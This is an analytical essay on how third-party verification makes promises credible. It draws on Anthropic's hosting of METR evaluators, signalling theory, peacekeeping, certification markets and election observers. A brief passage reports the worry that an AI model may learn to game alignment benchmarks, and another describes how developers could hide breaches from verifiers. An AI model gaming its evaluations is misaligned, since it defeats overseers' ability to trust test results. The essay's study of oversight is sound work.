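# Verifying commitments through a third party that only one side accepts

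## What verifying a promise involves and who has to accept the verifier

In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. No rival developer or government had chosen METR for the task.

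Third-party verification is a way to make a promise believable. One party states what it will do, others doubt it, and an outsider such as an election observer, weapons inspector or financial auditor looks and reports. A *commitment* here is a stated promise about future conduct that its maker may later have reason to break. The *host* makes the commitment and lets the outsider in. The *verifier* is the outside body that checks whether the host keeps the commitment. The *audience* is everyone who has to decide whether to believe the commitment, which for an AI developer means rivals, governments, customers and the public.

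A host could publish its evidence instead of using an outside verifier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not do this because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The audience also has grounds to discount what an interested party reports about itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while disinterested outsiders often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. A verifier with inside access is meant to combine that knowledge with that credibility.

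### Two ways for acceptance to be one-sided

When two states sign a treaty that names the inspectors, both the host being inspected and the audience for the findings have accepted the verifier. Acceptance is one-sided when only one of them has accepted it.

In one form, the host admits a verifier that the audience did not choose, as Anthropic did with METR. Such a verifier may see a great deal, so the audience mainly doubts the selection, since the host could have picked someone friendly or someone unlikely to look in the right place. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that experts have raised this worry about AI evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them.

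In the other form, the audience trusts a verifier that the host refuses, so the verifier has to work from outside with whatever the host cannot hide. The refusal need not be explicit. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that a developer's ordinary terms of service can deter independent researchers, because a broad reading of a ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" covers much of what such researchers do. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. Even with that protection, outsiders have incomplete information. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information under what exact conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

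People use "third party" for different arrangements. Longpre and Appel reserve it for researchers who have no contract with the developer, and call contracted research "second-party". By their definitions, an evaluator working inside a company on negotiated terms is closer to a second party than a third, though Anthropic calls such evaluators "third-party". Whether a verifier is accepted also depends on the audience. A business customer might accept METR's word while a foreign government gives it no weight, in which case both sides would accept the verifier when the promise is made to the customer, but only one side would when it is made to the government.

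### Evaluating a system and verifying a promise

AI evaluators usually put questions or scenarios to a system and analyse how it responds, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. They want to know what the system can do, such as help someone hack a company, and whether it misbehaves. Verifying a promise, by contrast, means finding out whether the developer did what it said it would do. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, and verification as confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example a figure for the computing power used in training. Verification therefore relies on material that cannot be obtained by questioning the model, including training records, governance documents and interviews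 with staff.

Whether a developer kept its promises is a separate question from whether its models are dangerous. A developer might break its promise to protect a model that turns out to be harmless, or keep every promise and still release something dangerous because none of the promises covered the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provides a mild example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This offers some reassurance about the danger but leaves open whether Anthropic applies its own thresholds correctly.

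Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verification is, for now, the wrong thing to ask of outsiders. She thinks checking commitments is a valuable role but worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. A verifier needs a claim precise enough to be true or false. In her view, companies' claims about loss-of-control risk (the risk that AI systems escape human control) are far too general for that, and no settled method exists for measuring the risk. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators are not lying, but could form their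 own view of the hard judgement calls.

Her objection is convincing for claims about the world, such as "our models pose little risk of escaping control", but much less so for promises about conduct, such as a promise to publish a document by June. Most of what AI developers promise falls between the two, and the useful test is whether anyone can say in advance what would count as a breach.

### What would prove a breach

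A promise to publish a report is the easiest to check, because any reader can see whether the document came out on time. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. It is similarly easy to find out whether a company has such an evaluator, but harder to find out whether the evaluator is independent. A published report needs a verifier only when there is doubt about whether its contents are accurate or whether the company left anything out. To settle that doubt, the verifier has to see the information behind the public text. METR had a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, along with a large amount of other non-public data.

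Promises to apply safeguards at a capability threshold are harder to verify. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls them if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. In the primer's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

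To prove a breach here, a verifier has to establish both that the model had the capability and that the safeguards were missing or too weak. Establishing the capability is the main difficulty. Nobody can run the direct experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, so testers use easier stand-in tasks. A model may look weak on these because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or look strong because it had memorised similar problems. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near. That is prudent, but people can still disagree about whether a model has reached the earlier threshold. METR's doubt about Anthropic's models, for example, concerned an *early warning* threshold.

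One record of a forbidden training run proves that a developer broke a promise not to train a system, but the developer can never quite prove that it kept the promise, because the run could have taken place on machines that nobody showed the verifier. If the promise was not to deploy the system, everyone can see a public release. But Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer might use a dangerous system only internally, or offer it only to selected customers, and then no test of its public products would reveal the breach.

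A promise to slow down is the vaguest kind, because it doesn't specify what the new pace should be compared with. A company might be moving more slowly than it could and still faster than it did last year. Pace is also hard to measure, even from inside. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the assessment's headline finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. A call for everyone to slow down is not a promise to do so alone, so this was not a breach.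 A pledge about pace can be broken only if it names a quantity, a baseline and a date. A promise to pause one named training run between two dates is far easier to check, but it is really a promise of the "not training" kind.

### How far a report should move belief

Verifiers make mistakes, so their reports are evidence, not proof. The *detection rate*, p, is the chance that the verifier reports a breach when there is one, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that it reports one when there is none. In a *clean report*, the verifier states that it found no breach. In an *adverse report*, it states that it found one.

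Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the audience's new belief. Write π for the probability of compliance that the audience assigned before the report. Then:

- after a clean report, the probability of compliance is π(1 − f) / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)(1 − p)]
- after an adverse report, it is πf / [πf + (1 − π)p]

Suppose the audience initially thinks the host is 50% likely to comply, with p = 0.8 and f = 0.05. Among 1,000 such hosts, 500 keep their promise and 500 break it. The verifier clears 475 of the compliant hosts and, because it misses one breach in five, 100 of the others. Of the 575 hosts with clean reports, 475 are compliant, or about 83%. Of the 425 with adverse reports, only 25 are compliant, or about 6%.

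An adverse report is stronger evidence than a clean one. A clean report multiplies the odds of compliance by (1 − f)/(1 − p), here 4.75, while an adverse report divides them by p/f, here 16. Clean reports are weaker because this verifier misses breaches fairly often but seldom raises a false alarm. Raising the detection rate p to 0.95 would increase belief in compliance after a clean report from 83% to 95%.

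The table gives the same calculation for audiences with different starting points, and for a much weaker verifier, keeping f at 0.05.

| Belief in compliance before the report | Clean report, p = 0.8 | Adverse report, p = 0.8 | Clean report, p = 0.3 | Adverse report, p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 54% | 2% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 83% | 6% | 58% | 14% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% | 92% | 60% |

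A clean report from the weaker verifier hardly changes anyone's belief about whether the promise was kept. If p and f were equal, no report would change it, because an adverse finding would be equally likely with or without a breach.

One-sided acceptance affects the calculation because each audience uses the values of p and f that it believes. Suppose two readers both start out 50% confident that the promise was kept, and see the same clean report. One thinks the verifier would probably have caught a breach, and ends at 83%. The other suspects that the host picked a verifier who would miss it, puts p at 0.3, and ends at 58%. Neither has reasoned badly. The values also depend on both the verifier and the promise. The same group might be nearly certain to notice a missing report but have little chance of finding a hidden training run. In threshold testing, poor prompting lowers p and memorised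 answers raise f.

### Four conditions for a credible check

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives Anthropic's list of what outside evaluators need: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These all matter, but they concern the evaluator and its terms of work. They leave out the host's choice to admit an evaluator, and a doubtful audience can learn something from that choice before any report exists.

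If hosts that mean to cheat would refuse the verifier, a host's decision to admit it should raise the audience's starting belief that the host will keep its promise above 50%. If they would admit it as readily as honest hosts, that belief should stay at 50%.

The report also has to be truthful. If a verifier gives a clean report whatever it finds, p and f are both zero, and its clean reports are no evidence of compliance, however much it saw. An honest and skilled verifier still needs enough access, because it cannot detect a breach in records it never sees.

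Finally, the findings have to reach the audience in a form that it can read or check. If a host can block adverse reports, the audience cannot tell whether silence means there was nothing adverse to report. Redactions can cause a subtler problem by making published conclusions harder to check. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and those who never accepted METR have the least reason to do so.

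## What a party reveals by letting a verifier in

A host that admits a verifier takes a risk it could have avoided, so the audience can ask what sort of host would take it. Economists treat such choices as signals, using a basic model from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the model, employers cannot see an applicant's ability but can see whether the applicant has a degree, and studying does not make anyone more productive. A degree can still show ability if it is easier for able people to get. In *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of LSE lecture notes, the condition is that the degree's cost is "negatively correlated with productivity".

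Suppose graduates earn 20 more than other people, and a degree costs an able student 10 in fees and effort but a less able student 30. Able students gain 10 by getting the degree and less able students would lose 10, so only the able ones get it, and employers are right to pay graduates more. If the degree cost everyone 10, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

A sincere host intends to keep its commitment, and an insincere host intends to break it. A *costly signal* here is an act that informs an audience because it burdens an insincere host more than a sincere one. A company that admits an evaluator pays for desks and staff time and risks leaking its trade secrets. A state that admits inspectors risks one of them passing on military secrets. These burdens fall on sincere and insincere hosts alike, so an audience cannot infer sincerity from a host's willingness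 to bear them, but an insincere host has more reason to fear getting caught.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) draws a related distinction between two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. A host's spending on a verifier is a sunk cost. The prospect of an embarrassing report ties the host's hands because, apart from false alarms, it can expect such a report only if it breaks its promise.

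In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of cost. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that this result depends on treating the two kinds separately. Mobilising troops costs money whatever the outcome, but it also improves the state's chances if war comes, and bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. Admitting a verifier also combines the two kinds of cost, so there is no general reason to think that only sincere hosts will do it.

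### A worked example

Whether insincere hosts stay away depends on their chance of getting caught. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a host, admitting a verifier costs 2, and an adverse report turns the 10 into minus 10. A host that refuses gets nothing. An insincere host receives a clean report with probability 1 − p, where p is the detection rate, and an adverse one with probability p. It pays the 2 either way, so its expected payoff is

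10(1 − p) − 10p − 2 = 8 − 20p.

This expected payoff is negative when p is above 0.4, so an insincere host is then better off refusing the verifier. The same calculation applies to a sincere host, with the false-alarm rate f in place of p. At f = 0.05 its expected payoff is 7, so it admits the verifier.

The outcome is *separating* if only sincere hosts admit a verifier and *pooling* if insincere hosts do too, in which case the audience learns nothing from admission alone. The table shows the results for an audience that starts at 50%, with f still at 0.05.

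| Detection rate p | Insincere host's expected payoff | Does it admit the verifier? | Belief in the host after admission | Belief after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | yes | 50% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 2 | yes | 50% | 58% |
| 0.5 | −2 | no | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | −8 | no | 100% | 100% |

At p = 0.3, both sincere and insincere hosts admit the verifier, and even a clean report raises the audience's confidence that the host is sincere only from 50% to about 58%. At p = 0.5, only sincere hosts admit the verifier, so the audience learns that the host is sincere from the admission alone, and the report adds nothing. Much of a good verifier's value therefore comes from deterring insincere hosts from admitting it.

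A larger penalty has a similar effect to a better verifier. If an adverse report left the host with minus 30, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the verifier with p = 0.3 would be good enough.

Making admission burdensome is a poor substitute for making detection likely. A loss that falls equally on both kinds of host can add to the deterrent effect of detection, but it cannot separate them by itself. At p = 0.3, an insincere host expects a payoff of 4 before subtracting the loss from admitting the verifier, while a sincere one expects 9. Any loss between 4 and 9 would therefore deter only the insincere host. If p and f were equal, both would expect the same payoff, and no loss could separate them. If the risk of leaks pushed the loss above 9, sincere hosts would refuse too.

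The host decides using its own estimate of p, which the audience may not share. This is a serious problem when the host chose the verifier. Suppose the host knows that its verifier would catch only 30% of breaches, while the audience believes the figure is 80%. The audience will wrongly conclude that no insincere host would have dared to let this verifier in. A suspicious audience can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the host's decision to let a verifier in when that decision really was risky.

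The example also simplifies by assuming that being believed is worth 10 to sincere and insincere hosts alike. An insincere host may gain more, because it can keep doing the forbidden thing while rivals who trust it hold back. If being believed were worth 20 to such a host, and an adverse report still left it with minus 10, it would admit any verifier with a detection rate below 0.6.

The example also assumes that a clean report is worth 10 regardless of how much it convinces the audience. Suppose instead that its value is proportional to the audience's final belief, so that a report that leaves the audience at 50% is worth 5. At p = 0.3, if every insincere host let the verifier in, a clean report would be worth only about 5.8 and an insincere host would expect to lose about 1. Some would therefore refuse, which would make clean reports more convincing and so more valuable. The balance is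 reached when about 54% of insincere hosts let the verifier in. Admitting the verifier then raises the audience's belief from 50% to 65%, and a clean report raises it to 71%. Economists call this outcome semi-separating, and it is probably closer to most real cases than one in which all or none of the insincere hosts let the verifier in.

It also avoids an oddity in the lower half of the table. If the audience were certain that only sincere hosts admit verifiers, it would have to treat every adverse report as a false alarm. Insincere hosts would then face no penalty for an adverse report and would have no reason to refuse verifiers.

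### Peacekeepers as a signal

The same problem arises in civil wars. After a ceasefire, each side has promised to stop fighting and must judge whether the other means its promise. Disarming is dangerous if the opponent is only pausing to regroup. *Peacekeepers as Signals* (Fortna and Martin, 2009) models consent to peacekeeping as a way for a side to show that it means to keep the peace.

In the model Yuen describes in *Negotiating Peacekeeping Consent*, peacekeeping is a burden on the belligerents because it may require them to disarm, withdraw troops, give up territory or submit to verification. Under some conditions, only reliable belligerents will accept that burden, so consent distinguishes them from the rest. Under others, some insincere belligerents also accept it, so consent may be a bluff. The burden has to be heavy enough to deter bluffing but light enough that a side that wants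 peace will accept it, like the range between 4 and 9 in the example. No side consents if the burden outweighs what it expects to gain from peace, which is one reason many civil wars end without peacekeepers.

Yuen objects that this treats the burden of peacekeeping as fixed, so that belligerents can only accept or refuse it. In practice they bargain over it. They can limit the mission's tasks, confine it to certain areas, or set conditions on how many troops come and from where. Sudan's government repeatedly refused a UN mission in Darfur, then relented when the United States and China proposed a joint force of the UN and the African Union.

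An insincere side has a reason to seek limits on peacekeepers, but it may also need them there, because a suspicious opponent would not otherwise stop fighting. Yuen gives the example of the 2012 UN observer mission to Syria. Both sides agreed to a ceasefire, then brought in arms from outside, reorganised their forces and resumed the war. But sincere belligerents also ask for limits when they doubt that the peacekeepers will protect them. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel group in Rwanda's civil war, sought restrictions on the UN mission there because it did not trust the UN to act impartially.

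To test the argument, Yuen collected the terms of consent for ceasefires in civil conflicts from 1947 to 2011 and used 172 of them in her analyses. She expected peace to fail most often under restricted missions, less often where there was no consent to peacekeeping, and least often where consent came without restrictions. She reports that the statistics support her reasoning. Restrictions are a sign that at least one side is less committed to the peace process, though they do not show whether that side plans to cheat or fears being cheated. On this account, an audience should pay more attention to the terms on which a host admits a verifier than to the fact that it admits one.

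Outsiders can also pay for consent. *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining* examines up to 163 civil wars after the Cold War and finds that foreign aid made unrestricted consent more likely. Such aid weakens the signal that consent sends, though it may be well worth giving. In the worked example, a reward of 3 for admitting a verifier would turn the admission cost of 2 into a gain of 1. Insincere hosts would then admit a verifier at any detection rate below 0.55, instead of only below 0.4.

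### Does peace last longer with peacekeepers?

If consent to peacekeeping carries information, or if peacekeepers prevent cheating once they arrive, peace should last longer where they are present. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, tested this on civil wars since 1944, and the raw figures offer little support for it.

| Civil wars compared | War resumed without peacekeepers | War resumed with peacekeepers |
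| --- | --- | --- |
| All since 1944, any peacekeepers | 31 of 74 (42%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| After the Cold War, any peacekeepers | 9 of 21 (43%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| After the Cold War, no clear winner, UN peacekeepers only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Fortna warns that the first two rows don't settle whether peacekeeping works, because peacekeepers aren't sent to wars at random. The comparison would overstate their effect if they went mainly where peace was likely to last anyway, and understate it if they went where peace was fragile. There is good evidence of the second bias. Peace tends to be more stable after one side wins outright, and after the Cold War the UN rarely sent peacekeepers to wars that ended in victory. The gap is wider in the last row, which leaves those wars out.

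Fortna dealt with selection by first examining where peacekeepers go and then estimating their effect with controls for the difficulty of each case. She surveyed earlier research and found many factors that might matter, including how the war ended, whether the parties signed a treaty, how many people died, how many factions fought and whether the country had easily looted resources such as diamonds. She also used duration models, which estimate the risk that war resumes at each point in time, given that peace has held until then. These models distinguish Rwanda's return to war in 1990, after 26 years of peace, from its return in 1994, after less than a year. They also account for wars that had not resumed when the data ended but still might.

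With these adjustments, peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than 55%. Fortna found that consent-based missions tend to go to the harder cases, such as stalemates between a government and rebels. Her companion study of wars between states, *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), also examined where peacekeepers were sent and found a significant effect.

The 55% does not measure how much consent reveals. Fortna's data include enforcement missions, which do not need the belligerents' consent. Peacekeepers also do more than verify. They may separate armies, train police and run elections. Unarmed observer missions are closest to pure verification, and war resumed after only 2 of the 8 in her data, but eight cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, criticise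 earlier work for comparing only the presence and absence of missions, and argue that the number and type of personnel influence how long peace lasts.

Statistical controls also cannot remove differences that nobody can observe, most clearly a belligerent's private intentions. Two wars may look equally difficult in the data even though the parties to one are more sincere and therefore more willing to accept peacekeepers. Part of the measured effect would then come from who consented, not from what the peacekeepers did. This is a flaw in the evidence for anyone deciding whether to send a mission. It matters less to an audience that only wants to know whether to trust a party that has consented, because consent would be a good sign under either explanation. But that audience would be wrong to expect the same result from a reluctant party it had pressed into accepting peacekeepers.

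### Submitting the use of force to the Security Council

In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson (2006) asks why a powerful state that could use force alone would submit its plans to an international organisation (IO). He answers that other governments cannot tell whether the state's aims are limited or whether it is starting a campaign to dominate a region. By going through a neutral body, the state accepts burdens that a more aggressive state would refuse.

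Thompson lists four constraints on a state that works through an international organisation. The state loses freedom of action because its goals must be acceptable to others, it has to bargain to reach common positions, and it has to wait. It also faces more scrutiny afterwards, since other members will compare what it does with what it said. Delay and bargaining are inconvenient for any state in a hurry, but lost freedom and added scrutiny hurt a state with ambitious aims much more than one with limited aims. For example, a state that wants only to reverse an invasion loses little if the organisation forbids it to go further, but a state that wants to conquer the invader would have to give up its main aim.

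What outsiders learn also depends on who belongs to the body. They learn little from the approval of like-minded allies, who would probably have approved anyway. The UN Security Council has fifteen members with diverse interests, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Because a request to the Council might well fail, outsiders learn something from a party's decision to make one.

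Thompson tests this on the Gulf War of 1990–91. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Arab governments feared that the United States wanted lasting control of the region, and Soviet officials worried that American troops would never leave Saudi Arabia. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq on 6 August. American and British ships could have enforced it from the start, but the United States let vessels through until a further resolution on 25 August allowed it to stop them. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on tighter wording than the Americans wanted. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, argued against going back to the Council for permission to attack, warning that "We risk amendments." The United States went back anyway and, on 29 November, got a resolution that authorised force but gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw, a later deadline than the Americans had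 hoped for.

The delay gave Iraq time to dig in, and President George Bush worried that Americans would die because of it. Going to the Council also brought support that the United States would not otherwise have had. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of backing an attack. Almost forty countries eventually contributed personnel, and the United States received $54 billion, mostly from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Germany. When the ground war ended, American forces stopped short of Baghdad. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed.

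That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were other good reasons not to occupy Iraq, including two that Thompson acknowledges, the cost of an occupation and the fear of leaving a power vacuum in the region. The conditions that allies set in November are stronger evidence, because governments changed their position according to whether the United States accepted the Council's limits. Some of that change had to do with domestic politics. Thompson argues that foreign leaders learn about a state's intentions from the burdens it accepts, while their publics, who follow the details less closely, take the Council's approval as a sign that the war serves more than one country's interests.

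Submitting to the Council can show what a state intends at the time, but it cannot hold a powerful state to those intentions. Thompson points out that the United States abandoned the UN route before it invaded Iraq in 2003. This limit matters for any promise about future conduct, because a host that was sincere when it let a verifier in may later change its mind, and having let the verifier in offers no protection against that.

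### What a refusal means

A well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, implies that an audience can learn as much from hosts that refuse a verifier as from hosts that accept one. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, trace the argument to work by Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), among others.

In a simple example, ten sellers have goods with qualities from 1 to 10. Each seller can prove its quality at no cost, and buyers pay for unproven goods according to their average quality, which is 5.5 if everyone stays silent. Sellers with goods of quality 6 or more do better by proving it. Once they do, the average among the silent sellers drops to 3, so sellers with qualities 4 and 5 come forward. The average then drops to 2, and the seller with quality 3 comes forward, followed by the one with quality 2. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from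 proof, so buyers know that a silent seller's goods have quality 1.

Applied to promises, the argument implies that every sincere host will admit a verifier, so the audience should read refusal as guilt. The conclusion holds only if every sincere host can prove its good conduct without much burden and the audience knows this. If some hosts have innocent reasons for refusing, guilty ones can hide among them.

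*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) discusses a version of this problem that goes back to Dye (1985), in which some sellers have no information about the quality of their own goods. A buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding bad news or has no information, so disclosure to the market remains partial.

Secrecy has a similar effect on hosts. Suppose half of 100 hosts are sincere, and the verifier is good enough that every insincere host refuses it. If every sincere host accepts, refusal proves insincerity. If 20% of the sincere hosts refuse because they have valuable secrets, 10 of the 60 refusers are sincere, so the audience should put a refuser's chance of sincerity at 17%. If 60% of them refuse, the chance is 38%, and an audience that started at 50% has not learned much from the refusal. Trade secrets and military secrets are plausible reasons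 to refuse, and so is distrust of the particular verifier, as with the Rwandan Patriotic Front.

Protecting a host's secrets can make refusal more informative. If the verifier can credibly promise not to leak anything, a sincere host has less reason to refuse, so refusal becomes stronger evidence that a host is insincere. But secrecy rules may also stop the verifier from telling the audience what it found.

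For the same reason, a less thorough check can be more informative if a more thorough one would deter honest hosts. Asseyer and Weksler find that a regulator who wanted to maximize transparency would not choose the most precise test available, because more sellers would take a less precise one and buyers could infer more about those who didn't. The worked example above gives a similar result more simply. A verifier that catches 50% of breaches at an admission cost of 2 attracts all the sincere hosts and none of the insincere ones. A more intrusive verifier that catches 90% at an admission cost of 9.5 attracts nobody, because even a sincere host expects to lose 0.5. The audience then still puts the chance that a host is sincere at 50%.

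### Who asks for the check

The unravelling argument assumes that the party with the private information decides whether to reveal it. Stahl and Strausz examine what changes when the buyer decides instead. They compare two markets with the same seller, buyer and certifier. In one, the seller can pay to have the good certified. In the other, the buyer can pay to have it inspected after seeing the seller's price.

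An example that fits their model shows the difference. A good is worth 10 to the buyer if its quality is high and 2 if it is low. High-quality goods cost 5 to make and low-quality goods cost nothing. Three in ten goods are high quality, so the average good is worth 4.4, which is less than a high-quality good costs to make. Without certification, high-quality sellers would leave the market.

When it is up to sellers to request certification, sellers with high-quality goods get them certified as long as the fee is below 5, and sellers with low-quality goods do not. The buyer then knows the quality of every good, even the uncertified ones, because a seller with a high-quality one would have had it certified. Stahl and Strausz call this use of certification a signalling device.

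When buyers request the inspection, the certifier earns the most by charging a fee of 2. High-quality sellers charge 6 to signal quality, and 43% of low-quality sellers bluff by charging the same. A buyer who sees that price is 50% sure that the quality is high, and pays for an inspection two times in three. If buyers always inspected, low-quality sellers would stop bluffing, but inspection would then be a waste of money, and if buyers stopped inspecting, the bluffing would return. In 20% of all sales attempts, the buyer pays 6 without checking, and half of those goods are bad. In another 20%, an inspection exposes a bluff and the sale falls through. Because the buyer decides whether to inspect, the buyer learns nothing about quality from the absence of an inspection.

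A certifier that sells to buyers sets its fee to keep them uncertain, because buyers will pay most for an inspection when they are most uncertain. In the example, the fee of 2 holds the buyer at 50%. A certifier that sells to sellers has no such incentive. Seller certification also leaves society better off than buyer certification whenever the certifier charges at least its costs. Buyer certification can be better when a subsidy pushes the fee well below cost, as it may for non-profit consumer organisations that test products for their readers.

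A promise is like a good whose quality the maker can choose. Stahl and Strausz also consider this case, by letting a seller capable of high quality produce low quality. They find that certifiers still earn more from sellers and that the welfare result does not change. The comparison therefore supports a presumption in favour of verification that the host requests. The audience learns something about a host who could easily have requested a check and didn't, but learns nothing about the host from its own failure to order an inspection.

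This case for host-requested checks depends heavily on the verifier being honest, however. Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier always tells the truth, and deliberately set aside the possibility of capture or bribery. They defend the assumption for car parts, where the supplier requests the testing in about 80% of cases, because a part that passed a dishonest test will fail on the road and expose the certifier to liability and a damaged reputation. Many broken promises would not come to light in that way. If the host picks a verifier that clears everyone, even an insincere host can safely ask for a check, so the audience can no longer take the request as evidence of sincerity.

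One compromise is for the audience to name the verifier and the host to decide whether to let it in. The host knows whether it means to keep its promise, so its decision is still revealing, and the audience has less reason to suspect that the verifier favors the host. But the host can then refuse by claiming, sometimes truthfully, that it objects to this verifier and not to verification itself.

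## When parties that intend to cheat also invite monitors

International election observation is the best-measured case of hosts choosing to let a verifier in. The host is the government in office, which commits to holding a fair election, and the audience includes voters and the foreign governments that decide on aid. Many governments that plan fraud invite observers, even though observers can do little without an invitation. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) lists Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe, Alexander Lukashenko, Alberto Fujimori and Slobodan Milošević among the leaders who sought reputable observers and then drew international condemnation for electoral fraud.

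### How refusal came to look like guilt

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista invited election observers from the Organization of American States and the United Nations. Both declined, saying they lacked the facilities. By 2006, according to Hyde, observers attended more than 80% of the world's elections. When Iran held its 2009 election without them, politicians and newspapers in several countries took their absence as a sign that the government had stolen the vote.

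Hyde explains the change as a signal that spread by imitation. From the early 1960s, and more openly in the 1980s, powerful states preferred to support democratic governments. A government that really was democratising could gain aid, investment and membership of international organisations, but only if outsiders could tell it apart from governments that weren't. Inviting observers helped because a cheating government would risk exposure. Leaders could also send this signal without losing an election and giving up power. Other governments copied the practice, and foreign governments came to believe that every honest government of uncertain reputation would invite observers, so a government that refused looked dishonest. The "pseudo-democrat" of the title is a government willing to manipulate elections. Its dilemma is that it looks guilty if it refuses observers and risks being caught if it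 invites them.

Her figures fit this account. Between 1960 and 1989, observers attended only 10% of the elections that had raised serious concerns about fairness beforehand, compared with 69% after 1989. The expectation never applied to every country. Established democracies in Western Europe and North America could go without observers because their elections were already trusted. One-party states had little to gain from inviting them, since nobody believed their elections were fair.

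This expectation weakens the signal. In the previous section's worked example, an insincere host refused any verifier with a detection rate p above 0.4. Suppose the audience now punishes refusal, lowering the host's payoff by 6 instead of 0. The insincere host then does better by admitting any verifier with a detection rate below 0.7, so some verifiers that used to separate sincere from insincere hosts no longer do.

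### The Armenian experiment

Some critics of this theory argue that inviting observers has no downside for a cheating government. If so, an invitation could never have signaled honesty. Hyde tested the claim on Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which President Robert Kocharian sought re-election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers to the first round in February and 193 to the second in March. They reported ballot-box stuffing, vote buying and intimidation, and found significant irregularities in more than a tenth of the polling stations they visited.

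The test depends on how mission leaders assigned observers to polling stations. They gave each team a list chosen arbitrarily from all the stations in the country, aiming to cover both town and countryside and to keep teams from overlapping. The people who made the lists knew little about a station except its location, and they told teams to follow the lists rather than go where they expected trouble or stay near a comfortable hotel. Hyde argues that this procedure, though not a lottery, was close enough to random to treat as such. If so, results at visited and unvisited stations should have been similar except for whatever the observers changed.

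In the first round, Kocharian averaged about 54% at unvisited stations and 48% at visited ones, a gap of 5.9 percentage points. The gap was 2 points in the second round. Stations that observers had visited only in the first round still gave him about 4 points less in the second, perhaps because local officials expected the observers to come back.

That carry-over complicates the second-round result. Of the stations that observers visited in the second round, 58% had already been visited in the first, compared with 34% of the others. If an earlier visit had an effect of 4 points, this imbalance would account for about 1 of the 2 points, so the second visit itself may have had only a small effect.

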